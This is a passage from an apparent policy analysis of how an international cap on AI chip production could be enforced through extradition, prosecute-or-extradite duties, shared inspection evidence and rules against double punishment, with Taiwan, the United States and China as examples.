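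Some of this pressure affects people who face no charges, such as employees not protected by their company's plea agreement. Klawiter finds that prosecutors charge only a limited share of these employees, but the rest cannot safely visit the United States or any country likely to extradite them, and their position may stay uncertain for years.

### A manager who stays at home

A fab manager, who works mostly at the fab, can avoid foreign travel more easily than a sales director, who has to meet foreign customers. Klawiter notes that executives near the end of their careers often care little about travelling, and that more foreigners will stay at home as prison sentences get longer.

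On the earlier assumptions, the median sentence in the memory-chip cases, seven months in prison, is equivalent to losing about $580,000. A sales director who could no longer travel might lose $150,000 a year for ten years, or $1.5 million, so he would accept the seven months. The fab manager might lose only foreign holidays that she values at $20,000 a year, or $200,000 over ten years, so she would refuse. Both would stay at home if the sentence were two years, which is equivalent to losing $2 million. These travel costs are invented, and they leave out the risk of arrest.

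This makes deterrence harder. Two years in prison was just enough to deter the engineer in the earlier example, but neither of these people would accept that sentence voluntarily. If the fab manager knows that her country will neither charge nor surrender her, she expects to lose at most the $200,000. Multiplied by the overall risk of 0.08, that comes to $16,000, about a tenth of the $150,000 that the engineer would lose by refusing to take part. Raising the American maximum to ten or twenty years would not change this figure, because she would never serve the sentence.

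In practice the threat would be somewhat greater, because the accused might have reasons to travel. TSMC has fabs abroad, chip engineers visit equipment suppliers, and a manager might have children at an American university. Ullings stayed free for almost nine years before she was arrested on a trip to Sicily. Washington could also put pressure on the employer, and a chipmaker with large American sales might then tell its staff to cooperate. But if the company had ordered the extra output itself, it might prefer to pay a manager to stay at home, where she could not testify against her superiors.

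Prosecutors also have to choose whether to announce a charge or keep it sealed. A public charge gives the accused a reason to negotiate, but also a reason not to travel. Sealing the charge makes an arrest abroad more likely, as with Pisciotti and Ma, but puts no pressure on the accused while they don't know about it.

### What an agreement could add

If every member of an agreement made undeclared production a crime and defined it in the same way, dual criminality would largely cease to be a problem between them. The laws would have to be in force before the cap took effect. Britain created a cartel offence in 2003, too late to cover the conduct Norris was accused of.

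The agreement could also serve as an extradition treaty between members that don't have one, as the UN Convention against Corruption can. It would not by itself remove constitutional bars like Germany's. Where such bars apply, members could accept a duty to prosecute or extradite, under which a state that refuses to surrender a suspect must submit the case to its own prosecutors. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking contains such a duty. In the hypothetical case, Taiwan could still refuse to surrender the manager, but it would have to submit the case against her to its prosecutors. Taiwan would have to write the duty into its own law, as it would the cap. Its Extradition Act already contains a version of this duty for citizens it declines to surrender for serious crimes committed abroad.

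The duty can work, but slowly. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had broken a similar duty in the Convention against Torture by failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom Belgium wanted to try. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. Habré was a foreigner accused of atrocities, and a government would probably be slower to act against a manager at its most valuable company. The duty also ends once prosecutors have genuinely considered the case. They can decide that the evidence is too weak, and a court that hears the case can acquit.

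Sharing evidence would make it harder for a member to excuse inaction by saying the case is weak. Inspectors could certify their chip counts in a form that every member's courts accept, and members could promise to question witnesses for one another. Taiwan and the United States have had an arrangement for legal assistance since 2002, although they have no extradition treaty. However, a company that knows its records may be used in a foreign criminal trial has more reason to hide them from inspectors. Members could reduce that incentive by limiting the use of inspection records to cases of deliberate concealment.

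### Sovereignty and double punishment

The main objection to extradition is that a state should judge its own citizens. Taiwanese voters might see an American trial of a TSMC manager as an attempt to control the company, especially if no American manager had ever stood trial in Taipei. A duty to prosecute or extradite partly addresses this objection, since the state can choose to hold the trial itself. The Dutch rule is another compromise, under which a foreign court tries the manager but she serves any sentence at home.

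Reciprocal extradition would be difficult in an agreement led by the United States and China. The two countries have no extradition treaty, and American courts would be unlikely to approve sending an Nvidia executive to China. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland could not extradite a Taiwanese man to China because he risked ill-treatment in detention there. China might then object to its executives facing arrest in Paris when nobody would surrender an American to Beijing. Prosecution at home seems to be the only arrangement both countries could accept.

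The other serious objection is that several countries might punish one person for the same chips. A manager could serve two years in prison in Taiwan and then be arrested in Frankfurt on an American charge. Extradition treaties usually forbid surrendering someone whom the requested state has already tried for the same offence, but they often do not cover trials in a third country. The US constitutional rule against double jeopardy does not prevent an American trial after a foreign one.

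An agreement could provide that a final judgment in one member state prevents prosecution in all the others. A friendly court might then protect an executive for life by giving her a small fine. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes an exception for trials held to shield the accused. If a chip agreement did the same, someone would have to decide which trials were shams. If the MIRI draft's Executive Council decided, the United States or China could block a finding against its own courts. A panel of independent judges could be more credible, but both countries would have to agree in advance to let foreigners review their courts' verdicts.
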